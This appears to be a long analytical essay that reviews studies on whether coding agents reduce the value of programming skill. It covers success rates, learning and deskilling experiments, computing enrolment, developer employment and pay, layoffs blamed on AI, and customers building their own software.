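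These success rates are out of date. Current models handle loose wording much better, and agents can ask what a user means. The comparison was also imperfect, because students who choose a programming course may differ from those who don't, and the earlier group had worked remotely. There may still be a difference between tasks that one plain sentence can describe and tasks with many cases to settle, such as the clinic's reminders.

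### Who chooses the task

Everyone in the Zurich study had the same tasks, while users of Claude Code chose their own. People tend to attempt what they think they can manage, which can hide the value of a skill. The figures below are invented, but they reproduce the success rates Anthropic reported for software workers and other occupations.

| | Software workers | Other occupations |
|---|---|---|
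| Share of tasks that are routine | 50% | 90% |
| Success on routine tasks | 44% | 31% |
| Success on hard tasks | 24% | 11% |
| Success overall | 34% | 29% |

Software workers are 13 points ahead on both easy and hard tasks, but only 5 points ahead overall, because they attempt more of the hard ones. The overall gap could instead exaggerate their advantage if they gave agents their dullest jobs and did the hard ones by hand. Anthropic's figures for occupations appear to be simple averages. Its comparison by expertise adjusts for the type and value of the work, but it estimates value from what similar jobs would cost on a freelance marketplace, and two jobs at the same price can differ greatly in difficulty.

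People also attempt harder work as models improve. In *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, Melas-Kyriazi describes a later study of 500 companies by Cursor and Suproteem Sarkar, which ran from July 2025 to March 2026. Messages about simple work rose 22 percent and messages about complex work rose 68 percent, mostly in the last six weeks. With better models, developers first did more work of the same difficulty, then took on harder work four to six weeks later. Requests about software architecture rose 52 percent and requests for code review rose 51 percent, while requests about the appearance of a page rose only 15 percent.

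This makes it hard to tell from success rates whether programming skill is losing value. In Anthropic's data, the gap between software workers and others stayed at about five points for seven months, though both groups succeeded more often by the end. Programming skill could have been adding more than before without widening the gap if software workers were moving on to harder projects, or adding less if other people were becoming more ambitious faster.

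### What counts as success

The studies also set different standards for success. Suppose the clinic manager asks an agent for text reminders, looks over a few sample messages and tells it they are what she wanted. In Anthropic's study, her confirmation could make the session count as a verified success, even if the program does nothing when a text fails to arrive. The grader in Zurich used a list of features, so students lost marks for a missing feature even if they hadn't noticed it was missing.

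Judging a program by the user's satisfaction misses faults the user doesn't notice, and noticing them is part of programming skill. Accountants and engineers might be satisfied about equally often even if the engineers' programs had fewer hidden faults. The engineers' programs could also have more, if the engineers misunderstood the accounting. Passing tests are better evidence than satisfaction, but only if the tests cover the difficult cases.

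A successful session may also add little to what the person was trying to achieve. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a trial with researchers who had not yet adopted coding agents. Anthropic gave 400 of them, chosen at random, free access to Claude Code for two months. Six months after the trial began, they had started 14 percent more empirical projects than the comparison group but had not submitted or posted more papers. The researchers knew their subject, and many of their sessions may have gone well. Papers often take longer than six months, so the extra projects could still lead to papers.

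Researchers could settle part of the dispute by giving accountants and engineers the same bookkeeping task and the same agent. They would run each finished program on cases that neither group had mentioned, such as an invoice with no due date or one that the client disputes, and count the failures. Some cases would favour people who know accounting and others people who know programming, so the researchers would have to choose the cases before seeing any of the programs.

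## Whether people can learn to solve problems without writing code

Anthropic's study of expertise found that people who know more about a task get more out of an agent, but many of its expert users must have learned their trade before agents existed. It isn't clear how the next generation will learn to wonder about an invoice with no due date. A commenter on the forum Hacker News, quoted in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), called this a "Catch-22". Using AI well takes an experienced engineer, and engineers gained their experience by working without it, so "how are we going to get new experienced engineers?" The worry rests on this argument:

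1. Good judgement about software comes from practice.
2. Agents take that practice away.
3. Nothing else replaces it.
4. So people who start out with agents will have worse judgement than those who learned earlier.

Researchers call such a loss deskilling, but the word can also refer to a skilled trade becoming unskilled and lower paid. Tom MacWright, a programmer whom Willison (2024) quotes, worried more about this second kind of deskilling, which could happen to programming even if every programmer stayed as capable as before.

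### Learning a new library with and without AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested what people learn from a programming task when AI helps with it. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Half of them, chosen at random, got a chat assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could see their code and write the whole solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks: writing a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run, and writing a function that looks up records and handles missing ones. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz about Trio without AI.

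Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, reported that the AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the other group 67 percent. The paper gives a smaller gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The gap was widest on questions about debugging. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors, typically three compared with one for people with AI, and had to fix them on their own. Some of those errors, such as calling a function without waiting for its result, forced people to figure out how Trio works.

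The researchers also watched recordings of the AI group and sorted people by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
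| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

These groups are tiny, and the 86 percent comes from just two people. Participants also chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious or able may have asked better questions. The seven who asked only about concepts scored about the same as people without AI, which suggests that this approach preserved learning but didn't add to it.

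Participants who pasted in the assistant's code scored about the same on the quiz as those who typed it out by hand, so typing out code seems to teach very little. The two people with the highest scores had let the assistant write the code, so people may be able to learn from machine-written code if they work to understand it.

The writer Tom Smykowski objects that the experiment shows how AI affects learning something new, not how it affects programmers in general (InfoQ, 2026). His objection is fair, since over half the participants had been coding for at least seven years and nothing suggests that they lost any existing skill. But beginners are learning something new nearly all the time, so the result may matter more for them.

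A bigger limitation is that the quiz covered only one library, Trio. An agent can supply details such as how Trio reports an error, and a developer may never need to know them. The quiz didn't test whether people could decide what a program should do or notice when it did the wrong thing. Participants also took the quiz minutes after the task, were paid a flat fee, and were told to work as fast as they could.

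### Experiments since then

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) came closer to testing whether people notice faults. Its 35 participants, who were students, academics and professional developers, each wrote one short Java method by hand and another with a chat model. The researchers then planted errors in each participant's two methods and in a third the participant had never seen, and asked them to find the errors. Participants found 88.5 percent of the errors in code they had written by hand, 80 percent in code they had produced with the model, and 66.9 percent in the unfamiliar code.

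Using the model saved about ten minutes of programming and added about 30 seconds to the search for errors. That trade-off is worthwhile for a single method, but it might not be for a large system that someone has to maintain for years. The model was also fairly weak. In the researchers' trials, it failed one of the three tasks on every first attempt, so participants often had to correct it. People who use a stronger agent may have less reason to look at the code and so know it less well. However, Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment with 21 people that found no major difference in comprehension.

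Understanding one program is different from having a skill that carries over to the next, and most experiments on lasting skill come from other subjects. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews them, and the results go both ways:

- About a thousand high-school students practised mathematics in a trial by Bastani and colleagues. Those with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better in practice but 17 percent worse than the comparison group in an exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores even more, with no detectable harm in the exam.
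- Contractor and Reyes found the opposite of harm among 211 people. Access to an assistant raised their later scores without AI by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and most of the gain was still there a week later. It came mainly from people who had asked for explanations.
- Barcaui gave 120 people a surprise test 45 days after they had studied. Those who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the usual way.

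Fan concludes that none of this evidence supports a claim about whole populations in either direction. The experiments are small and tied to particular settings, and the companies that hold records of millions of conversations don't know what their users can do without AI.

### Whether judgement comes from writing code

Few people doubt that judgement takes practice, but it is harder to say whether that practice has to include writing programs. Bolici and colleagues say that researchers usually think people need to be able to write code before they can interpret it well. If they are right, someone who has only directed agents would be a poor judge of the agents' work.

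But the two studies that Bolici and colleagues cite for this give it little support. By their account, one found that students could understand pieces of code they could not yet have written, and the other found that reading code is a prerequisite for writing it. A course might therefore begin with reading and judging programs, and teach writing later or not at all. Shen and Tamkin found harm to debugging, which suggests that such a course would still have to make students find faults themselves.

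Agents do seem to remove some practice of this kind. *Agents That Teach* (2026) describes how developers who met a problem used to search for answers, read explanations, compare possible fixes and write one they could justify, learning a good deal along the way without meaning to. With a coding agent, the error message goes to the model instead, and the developer may never know about it.

In the survey *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), engineers said that with AI they used a debugger less, read documentation less, and less often broke a large problem into parts before writing code. The last change is the most worrying, because many people who expect programming to survive think that breaking problems down is the part that will remain. These are engineers' impressions, not records of what they did, and they don't show whether people need to break problems down by hand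 to direct an agent well.

### Directing agents as practice

An optimist can reply that directing an agent is practice in solving problems. Someone who builds thirty programs a year with agents, instead of three by hand, sees ten times as many requests either become working software or go wrong.

Other fields offer some support for this. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes call-centre staff who, when their AI assistant broke down, still handled chats faster than they had before they first used it. Chess players who trained with computers gained about 11 rating points a year. But a chess computer replaces the opponent and the player still has to choose every move, whereas a coding agent can do the learner's part.

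Yao's own study followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and competitions that has no effective limits on AI. Yao couldn't see who was using AI, so he looked for the traces it would probably leave, such as more problems solved at the first attempt and fewer quick corrections. After the release of ChatGPT, users whose records showed more of this pattern improved a little less. Scoring one standard deviation higher on this pattern was associated with gaining about 18 fewer rating points, or 6 percent of the average gain.

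Users who had reached either of two elite contests that ban AI showed no clear loss. At the university contest, teams of newer users tended to score higher if their practice had shifted further towards the pattern, though that result was borderline. Yao suggests that these people use AI to add to their practice, while many others use it to replace practice. However, the study shows only associations, and people who are improving also solve more problems at the first attempt.

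In the tic-tac-toe experiment by Balepur and colleagues, some students directed an agent. Those who approved its edits file by file answered 78 percent of the questions about their code correctly, compared with 62 percent for those who accepted them automatically. Students who put technical detail into their requests also understood more than those who pasted in the instructions. The students who reviewed each file already knew more about web programming, so careful review may not explain the whole difference. Even they understood less on average than students who had written the code themselves.

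People also learn from practice only when they find out how they did. The clinic manager would hear about duplicate texts but perhaps not about failed ones, so she could direct a hundred more programs without learning anything about failed messages. Directing agents is probably good practice at saying what one wants and checking visible results, but it is likely to be poor practice at finding hidden faults unless someone else points them out.

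A teacher could design a course in which students solve problems without writing code. Students might direct an agent to build a billing program, predict which cases it will get wrong, and then see it run on cases the teacher has prepared. A good experiment would give one group a year of this course and another group a year of ordinary programming, then have both check programs with hidden faults. If the first group did as well as the second, people could learn to judge programs without writing code.

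### Whether experienced developers lose their skill

People who already have a skill could also lose it through disuse. The most direct evidence is a study, cited by Yao, of doctors who look for growths in the bowel. After their clinics introduced AI that points out such growths, the doctors found at least one in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4 percent before. The study compared two periods, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain part of the drop.

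No comparable study of programmers seems to exist. Such a study would have to test the same developers without AI before they started using agents and again a year or two later. Many developers refused to join METR's second trial because they didn't want to work without AI, but their reluctance doesn't show that they had lost the ability to.

An experiment with patent lawyers suggests that experience offers some protection. After three months with AI, senior lawyers did better than the comparison group on a task without AI. Junior lawyers did no better on average, but more of them did very well or very badly. According to Yao, the researchers concluded that AI had sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others.

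How much a loss of skill would matter depends on what people forget. Developers who forget how to write a loop can ask an agent, but they won't know to ask whether the loop skips some invoices if they no longer suspect that it might. Earlier programmers could safely forget machine code because compilers are far more reliable than agents have been so far.

### Whether programming teaches people to think

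If learning to program also made people better at solving other problems, those who skipped it would miss out on more than the ability to program. The mathematician Seymour Papert hoped for this effect in *Mindstorms* (1980). He had helped create Logo, a language in which children write instructions that steer a "turtle" around a screen or floor as it draws. Papert thought children would learn to treat a mistake as something to find and fix, and begin to think about their own thinking.

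Pea and Kurland tested in schools whether learning to program makes children better at planning. They asked children to plan an efficient order for a list of classroom chores. Children who had spent a year learning Logo planned no better than children who had not.

Later studies were more encouraging. In *The Cognitive Benefits of Learning Computer Programming*, Scherer, Siddiq and Sánchez Viveros (2019) combined 105 of them and measured effects in standard deviations. An effect of 0.5 means the average student who learned to program scored half a standard deviation higher than the average student who did not.

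| Kind of test | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Close to programming (near transfer) | 0.75 | 0.39 to 1.11 |
| Other abilities, such as mathematics or creative thinking (far transfer) | 0.47 | 0.35 to 0.59 |
| All tests | 0.49 | 0.37 to 0.61 |

An effect of 0.47 would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 68th percentile, which is a large benefit for a school subject. The true figure may be lower. Effects were smaller when the comparison group was also taught something, so part of the benefit may come from taking any interesting new course. Published studies also reported larger effects than unpublished ones. Students gained most in creative thinking, mathematics and awareness of their own thinking, and hardly at all in literacy.

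These results make Pea and Kurland's doubts look too strong, but they don't show that programming is the only or best way to learn to solve problems. Students might gain as much from a good course in mathematics or design. The studies also predate ChatGPT and compare learning to program with not learning to program. If the benefit comes from stating a procedure exactly and finding out why it fails, students who direct agents might get some of it, but nobody in these studies learned that way.

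### What students are choosing and how to teach them

The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) shows that American enrolment in computer and information science fell in autumn 2026 by 12.4 percent at four-year colleges, 12.3 percent at two-year colleges and 10.4 percent among graduate students. Total undergraduate enrolment rose by 0.6 percent, and enrolment in health subjects at four-year colleges rose by 6.2 percent. The figures are preliminary, and final ones are due in January.

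The data don't include students' reasons. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) attributes the year's changes in enrolment to uncertainty about AI in technology fields, the cost of college and new limits on federal loans for graduate students. The loan limits can't directly explain a drop among undergraduates. Reports that companies are hiring fewer young developers could put students off, whether or not AI caused the decline in hiring.

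Fewer computing students will probably mean fewer people who can program well, but the two numbers don't have to move together. The students who leave may be the least interested ones. Some who choose biology or accounting will learn to build software with agents there, and they won't appear in computing enrolment figures.

Teachers have little firm evidence about how to respond. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), from Stanford University's AI Hub for Education, covers all school subjects, not just programming. Schwartz (2026), in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, reports that only 52 of the 1,686 papers considered could establish cause and effect, up from 20 in the March edition. Students generally learned more when AI explained things or gave them practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use always helped. In the March edition, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues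 (2026) found that AI improved students' programming projects while they had access to it, but that results were mixed when they later worked alone.

The economist David Deming is more hopeful. In *The education of an AI skeptic* (2026), he counts 49 broadly positive results among 75 studies, most of them randomised trials, with 16 mixed or null and 10 negative. He thinks AI can be an excellent tutor and critic for students who do their own thinking first. He doubts that researchers are hiding bad results, because the proportion of positive findings was about the same among the 14 studies he could confirm had registered their plans in advance. Fourteen studies are too few to settle that. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, also describes an audit that found serious flaws in meta-analyses of such studies. All of those meta-analyses had favoured AI.

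Deming gives an example of how misleading assisted work can be. In a Brown University course that supposedly banned AI, students averaged 96 percent on a take-home exam. The professor suspected cheating and held the final exam in person, and the average fell to 49 percent. A committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which Yao cites, suggests letting students use AI freely on assignments in courses where the main assessment prohibits it. For students who will mostly direct agents, that assessment could include an agent-written program with a few faults that its tests don't catch.

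## Jobs, pay and the demand for software

American employment figures don't show a collapse in programming jobs so far, although the students who turned away from computing in 2026 may have expected AI to leave fewer of them. The economist James Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, counted a record 2.5 million software developers in February, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. But coding jobs as a whole have grown more slowly since then, and companies have hired fewer young people into occupations where AI can do much of the work.

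### How productivity can raise or lower employment

As in Tim O'Reilly's example of programmers who become ten times as productive, jobs grow only if output grows faster than output per developer. In general:

growth in jobs = (1 + growth in output) / (1 + growth in output per developer) − 1

Bessen estimates that output per developer, adjusted for changes in software prices, grew by 3.9 percent a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6.0 percent a year from 2022 to 2025. Total output grew faster, at about 9.3 percent a year. The table shows what that rate would mean for jobs. Its last row is a hypothetical case in which developers become 50 percent more productive within three years.

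| Growth in output per developer | Growth in output | Growth in jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 3.9% a year | 9.3% a year | +5.2% a year |
| 6.0% a year | 9.3% a year | +3.1% a year |
| 14.5% a year | 9.3% a year | −4.5% a year |

Bessen doesn't state which years the 9.3 percent covers, but it is probably the average since 2003. The number of jobs grew by 400,000, to 2.5 million, in just over three years, or about 5.5 percent a year. With productivity growing at 6.0 percent a year, output would have had to grow by nearly 12 percent a year to create that many jobs.

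He doubts that a 50 percent gain in productivity would reduce employment, since output per developer rose by 150 percent between 2003 and 2025 while employment grew. But that rise took 22 years, and as the last row shows, developers could lose jobs if a much smaller gain came quickly and demand didn't grow faster to match.

These figures also don't explain why jobs grew. Bessen calculates productivity by dividing output by the number of developers, so saying that output grew faster than productivity only restates that the number of developers rose. He attributes the job growth to elastic demand for software, meaning that the quantity people buy responds strongly to price and quality.

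An elasticity of 2 means that a 1 percent price cut raises the quantity bought by about 2 percent. If developers' pay were the only cost of software and companies passed on all their savings, a 50 percent rise in productivity would cut the price by a third. The number of developers would then fall by 18 percent with an elasticity of 0.5, stay the same with an elasticity of 1, and rise by 50 percent with an elasticity of 2.

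Software companies also have other costs, such as sales staff and computers. If developers' pay made up only half the price, the same rise in productivity would cut the price by a sixth, and jobs would grow only if the elasticity of demand were above about 2.2.

Bessen's figures are not enough to calculate the elasticity, because demand for software also grew for reasons unrelated to developers' productivity. Smartphones, for example, would have created a market for apps even if programming had not become easier. Narayanan and Kapoor also think demand is highly elastic. They point out that people can eat only so much more when food gets cheaper, whereas the amount of software has grown a millionfold, and a modern car runs on about a hundred million lines of code. These figures show how much room demand has had to grow, but not how much of the growth came from falling prices.

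The choice of price index affects Bessen's figures for output and productivity growth but not the number of jobs. Fleming (2024) reports that the official index for software fell by 1.8 percent a year from 2007 to 2022, while other researchers estimated a fall of 4.1 percent a year from 2008 to 2014. Using the faster decline would add about 2.4 percentage points a year to the growth of both output and productivity, and the two changes would cancel out.

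A narrower official measure also shows productivity growing faster. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Output per Worker for Information* (2025), output per worker at software publishers grew by about 0.9 percent a year from 2020 to 2022 and by 3.7 percent a year from 2022 to 2024. The measure covers everyone at those companies, including sales staff, and leaves out developers in other industries.

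Demand that is elastic now may not stay elastic. Bessen's example is the textile industry. During the nineteenth century, machines removed most of the labour needed to make a yard of cloth. Cloth became much cheaper, and people bought so much more of it that textile employment grew for over a century. By the middle of the twentieth century, people had plenty of clothes and cloth was already used for many other things, so further price cuts no longer raised sales by much, and employment fell.

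Software could follow the same path, but it is hard to know how far along it is. The flat use of new consumer apps may mean that some people already have all the apps they want. By contrast, *AI and the rise of software investment* (Maharaj, Forshay and Janocha Redmond, 2026) describes rapid growth in business investment in software from 2021 to 2024, before coding agents were widely available.

### Whether coding jobs have grown more slowly

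In *AI and Coder Employment* (2026), Federal Reserve Board economists Crane and Soto studied a wider group than Bessen did. They defined "coders" as people in occupations for which programming is an important skill, including software developers, database administrators and some scientists. Coders make up about 3.7 percent of American workers. According to a monthly household survey, their number grew by about 4.9 percent a year before ChatGPT and about 1 percent a year afterwards.

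AI may not have caused the slowdown. Interest rates started rising in March 2022, and people spent less online as the pandemic eased, so the industries that employ coders might have stopped growing even without AI. To allow for this, Crane and Soto compared coders with other workers in the same industries.

For example, suppose 600 of 1,000 coders work for software contractors, where the number of other staff grows by 4 percent, and 400 work for banks, where it shrinks by 1 percent. If the number of coders had changed at the same rates, the contractors would have added 24 coders and the banks would have lost 4, for a total of 1,020. If there are only 990, the shortfall of 30 is due to something that affected coders but not their colleagues.

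By this measure, something has slowed the growth in coders' jobs by about 3 percentage points a year since ChatGPT appeared. Over three years, that adds up to roughly 500,000 fewer jobs than there would otherwise have been. Crane and Soto don't conclude that AI eliminated 500,000 jobs. Many of the people who would have become coders found other work, some of it probably in management or other jobs that now involve more coding. The comparison also misses any jobs AI created by making whole industries grow.

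An occupation can shrink as a share of its industry without losing jobs, as happened with bank tellers. Cash machines took over much of their work, and the number of tellers fell far behind the growth of banking after 1980. But that number stayed about the same for years, partly because branches had become cheaper to run and banks opened more of them.

The estimate has other weaknesses. When Crane and Soto made their definition of coders somewhat broader or narrower, most of the results still pointed to a slowdown, but about half were no longer statistically significant. Coders had also been falling behind their colleagues by about 1 percent a year before ChatGPT. And from 2022, American companies had to spread the tax deduction for software development, including developers' salaries, over several years, which could have discouraged them from hiring coders in particular. But the gap opened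 mainly from the middle of 2024, which fits a gradual response to better AI tools better than a response to the tax change.

Bessen's record and this slowdown are compatible, because Bessen counts software developers and the slowdown covers coders of all kinds. Software developers made up about 1.4 percent of workers in Crane and Soto's data for 2022, or some 2.2 million people, which is close to Bessen's starting point. Growth of 1 percent a year would have added only about 200,000 coders of all kinds by early 2026, half the number of developers that Bessen says were added. Unless the two studies adjusted the survey in ways that explain the difference, the other coding occupations must have shrunk.

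### Programmers and software developers

"Computer programmer" is one of those other occupations, and its decline began long before language models. In American statistics, the title covers little more than coding. O*NET OnLine's *Computer Programmers* defines programmers as people who create, modify and test code from specifications written by developers or others. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* describes software developers as people who analyse what users need, design the software and plan how its parts will work together.

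| | Computer programmers | Software developers |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs in 2025 | 107,000 | 1,717,800 |
| Projected change by 2035 | −2% | +10% |
| Median pay, May 2025 | $100,390 | $135,980 |

The job figures for programmers come from Arizona State University's *Computer Programmers*, and the rest come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Narayanan and Kapoor think this contrast reflects a trend more than twenty years old. Employers have needed fewer people who only carry out someone else's design, and have paid them less, while needing more people who also decide what to build and take responsibility for the result. In their view, AI has only sped up the trend.

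The two occupations are harder to tell apart in practice. Crane and Soto found that, in a 2018 census survey, people the Census Bureau classed as software developers often listed writing code among their duties. Some of the decline in programmers is therefore probably a change of job title. The number of programmers also varies by source. In the household survey, they made up 0.29 percent of workers in 2022, or about 455,000 people, more than four times the number in the table.

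Causes other than AI are also possible. When the Department of Labor projected a 10 percent fall in programmers' jobs between 2023 and 2033, the careers publisher Vault listed reasons that included companies sending the work overseas and computer users writing their own programs.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) assume that technology will advance at about its past pace, so they don't settle what AI will do to either occupation. The agency warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if progress is much faster, and says that it has no data to estimate AI's effect on productivity in each industry. Its forecast of 10 percent more developers is best read as what would happen if AI changed work at about the same pace as earlier technologies.

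### Fewer openings for young people

The clearest change is among people at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month up to June 2026. It divides occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI, meaning how many of their tasks a language model could help with.

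Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others, up from a shortfall of 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable shortfall. The gap opened mainly because companies hired fewer young people, not because more of them lost or left their jobs.

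The 19 percent figure covers exposed occupations in general, including customer service as well as programming, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap remained when they left out computer occupations. Among software developers alone, employment has fallen sharply at ages 22 to 25, fallen modestly in the next age groups, and grown among older developers, according to a Stanford Digital Economy Lab dashboard updated in July 2026.

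Total employment can grow even when employment among young workers falls, because they are a small share of the workforce. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4 percent of the Stanford sample in November 2022. Suppose they made up the same share of a group of 1,000 developers. If the number of developers in that age group fell by a fifth, from 74 to 59, and the number of other developers grew by 5 percent, from 926 to 972, the total would still rise by 3 percent.

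The researchers are careful not to blame AI for the whole gap. In their summary of the results, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they give several reasons for caution:

- The gap shrinks when they take into account how much education each occupation requires.
- Some exposed and less exposed occupations had started to diverge before generative AI was in wide use.
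- The gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys.
- When they allow for changes in each company's overall hiring, the results point the same way but depend more on how they do the calculation.

The main sample also includes only companies that used ADP throughout the period, and it over-represents larger companies. If young developers had joined start-ups instead, these data would miss many of them.

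Some rival explanations fit the evidence poorly. The gap kept growing long after interest rates had peaked, and it didn't disappear when the researchers left out technology companies or accounted for remote work. It is also concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Where people use AI more to assist their own work, employment has held steady or grown. But according to the dashboard, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024 with the fullest set of controls, and other causes probably explain the earlier decline.

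Job advertisements support the same conclusion about timing. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) report in *The Customer Is the Builder* that an index of advertisements for software developers fell from 233.9 in February 2022 to 142.5 when ChatGPT was released, and stood at 78.3 in October 2026. Nearly three fifths of the total fall came before ChatGPT's release. Advertisements have risen by 16 percent since January 2025, the period in which coding agents spread.

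Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may affect young workers most because language models are good at supplying written knowledge, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer. Experienced workers also have knowledge they picked up on the job, such as the understanding of a program that Naur called its "theory". This explanation is plausible, but older developers may be safer partly because they already have jobs. A company that expects to need fewer people will usually stop hiring before it dismisses anyone, whatever its staff know. If experienced developers who are looking for work also have more trouble finding it, that would suggest that having a job protects developers more than experience does.

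### What has happened to pay

There is little sign yet that employers are paying less for programming skills, as they might if they wanted them less. Crane and Soto found no break in coders' average wages in 2022. In the ADP data, employers have adjusted the number of jobs rather than base pay, which excludes bonuses and shares. The median software developer earned $135,980 in May 2025, more than two and a half times the median for all workers.

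Average pay can hide a fall in demand when the mix of workers changes. Suppose a team has four senior developers on $150,000 each and one junior on $80,000, for an average of $136,000. If the junior leaves and the company hires no replacement, the average rises to $150,000 although nobody has had a raise. To find out whether employers value programming less, researchers would have to track what employers offer people with the same skills and experience from year to year. They would also have to count bonuses and shares, which can make up much of a developer's pay at a technology company.

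### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Announcements of layoffs give a more dramatic picture than these statistics. Narayanan and Kapoor looked into several and concluded that AI was seldom the real reason:

- **Block**, a financial technology company, announced 4,000 layoffs in February 2026, and its founder said that AI had made smaller teams possible. The company had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. One of its data scientists said she had seen "very limited gains in productivity" from AI.
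- **Snap** laid off about 1,000 people in April, and its chief executive mainly cited AI. An activist investor had been demanding cost cuts, and the company had made a loss every full year since 2017.
- **Intuit** cut 3,000 jobs in May, as it announced deals with Anthropic and OpenAI. The press linked the two, but the chief executive said that "none of it had to do with AI".

Companies have a reason to exaggerate AI's role when they explain layoffs or hiring freezes, because AI sounds better to investors than a shortage of money. In one survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 59 percent of American hiring managers admitted to emphasising AI for this reason.

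Since March 2025, New York State has asked companies that file notice of a mass layoff to tick a box if AI was involved. By late May 2026 only one had done so, the coffee company Nespresso, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. This may understate AI's effect on jobs, because companies may interpret the question narrowly or prefer not to put such a statement in a government record. The form also covers only layoffs, while the research on young workers suggests that AI mostly affects hiring.

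Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a survey of more than 1,000 executives. Only 2 percent had made large staff cuts because of AI they were already using, but 21 percent had done so because of what they expected AI to do. Narayanan and Kapoor see this as a sign of how misleading stories about AI influence executives. But people laid off because their employer expects too much of AI have still lost their jobs because of AI, even if no machine can do their work. If the expectation turns out to be wrong, the employer will have to hire again. A company that stops recruiting because of what it expects AI to do would also look the same in the employment figures as one whose agents had already replaced its junior developers.

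### Customers who build their own software

Demand for software could grow while demand for software developers falls, if other people build it. The manager at the clinic might have an agent write the reminder program instead of subscribing to one. Malo and colleagues, at the University of Utah, set out the costs a customer should compare. Buying means paying for the subscription and for fitting the product to the customer's other systems. Building means paying for the agent, for checking, running and maintaining the program, and for any damage the program does when it fails. Here is an invented comparison over three years, with staff time at $50 an hour.

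| Cost | Buying | Building |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription, $180 a month | $6,480 | – |
| Charges for the coding agent | – | $100 |
| Checking before use, 20 hours | – | $1,000 |
| Maintenance, 2 hours a month | – | $3,600 |
| Hosting, $20 a month | – | $720 |
| A 10% chance of a failure that costs $5,000 | – | $500 |
| Total | $6,480 | $5,920 |

Building is slightly cheaper here, but one more hour of maintenance a month would add $1,800 and make it the more expensive option. A free coding agent would save only $100. Better agents will therefore change the decision mainly if they also reduce the time people spend on checking and maintenance.

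Some organisations are already building software instead of buying it. Malo and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026, with 1,719 responses from 97 countries. Thirty-two percent of respondents said their organisation had passed up at least one purchase, of a whole product or a single feature, because coding agents let it make its own. This figure counts a company that skipped one small add-on the same as one that replaced its accounting system. The survey didn't measure how much money vendors lost or whether the home-made tools worked.

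Other evidence shows little shift from buying software to building it. In a 2026 survey, 18.6 percent of the 13,338 developers who build software for use inside their organisations said they were replacing paid vendors, while 77.3 percent said they were building small scripts. In the national accounts, ready-made products rose from 46.3 percent of American software investment in 2022 to 49.6 percent in 2025, and software that companies built for themselves fell from 14.0 to 13.3 percent. But the accounts value software built in-house by what companies pay their developers, so the figure doesn't rise if the same developers build twice as much with agents, or if someone who isn't a developer, such as a clinic manager, builds a tool.

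Writing a replacement for commercial software is also much quicker than making the replacement ready for use. In the autumn of 2026, agents and volunteers in the open-source project Craft produced 12 applications in 12 days as alternatives to products such as Photoshop, Word and AutoCAD. The applications totaled more than 2.6 million lines of code. In its own plans, the project rated the typical application 50 percent ready for real work.

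None of this shows that people without programming skills are building the software. McKinsey asked about organisations, many of which employ developers. Malo and colleagues expect the early builders to be small teams that know their own field well and have technical support, and they think agents might later let anyone who can use a computer commission a private tool. Narayanan and Kapoor expect otherwise, because they think the real barrier was always judgement and accountability, not learning a programming language. The Zurich results give their view some support, since students who knew more about programming built better apps even though they saw no code. But a lawyer or a clinic manager may not need a developer's skill to make a small private tool that saves them from buying one.

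Even if many companies built their own software instead of buying it, developers' jobs might move to different employers more than they disappeared. Software publishers employed only about 10 percent of American software developers in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Finance and insurance employed 11 percent, manufacturing 8 percent, and firms that design computer systems for clients 29 percent. If a bank cancels a software subscription and has its own developers build a replacement, it needs more of their time, while the vendor needs less of its developers' time. The vendor's developers wrote one product for thousands of customers, so the total work could rise if each customer built its own version. Building would stay cheaper than buying only if agents did nearly all of that extra work.

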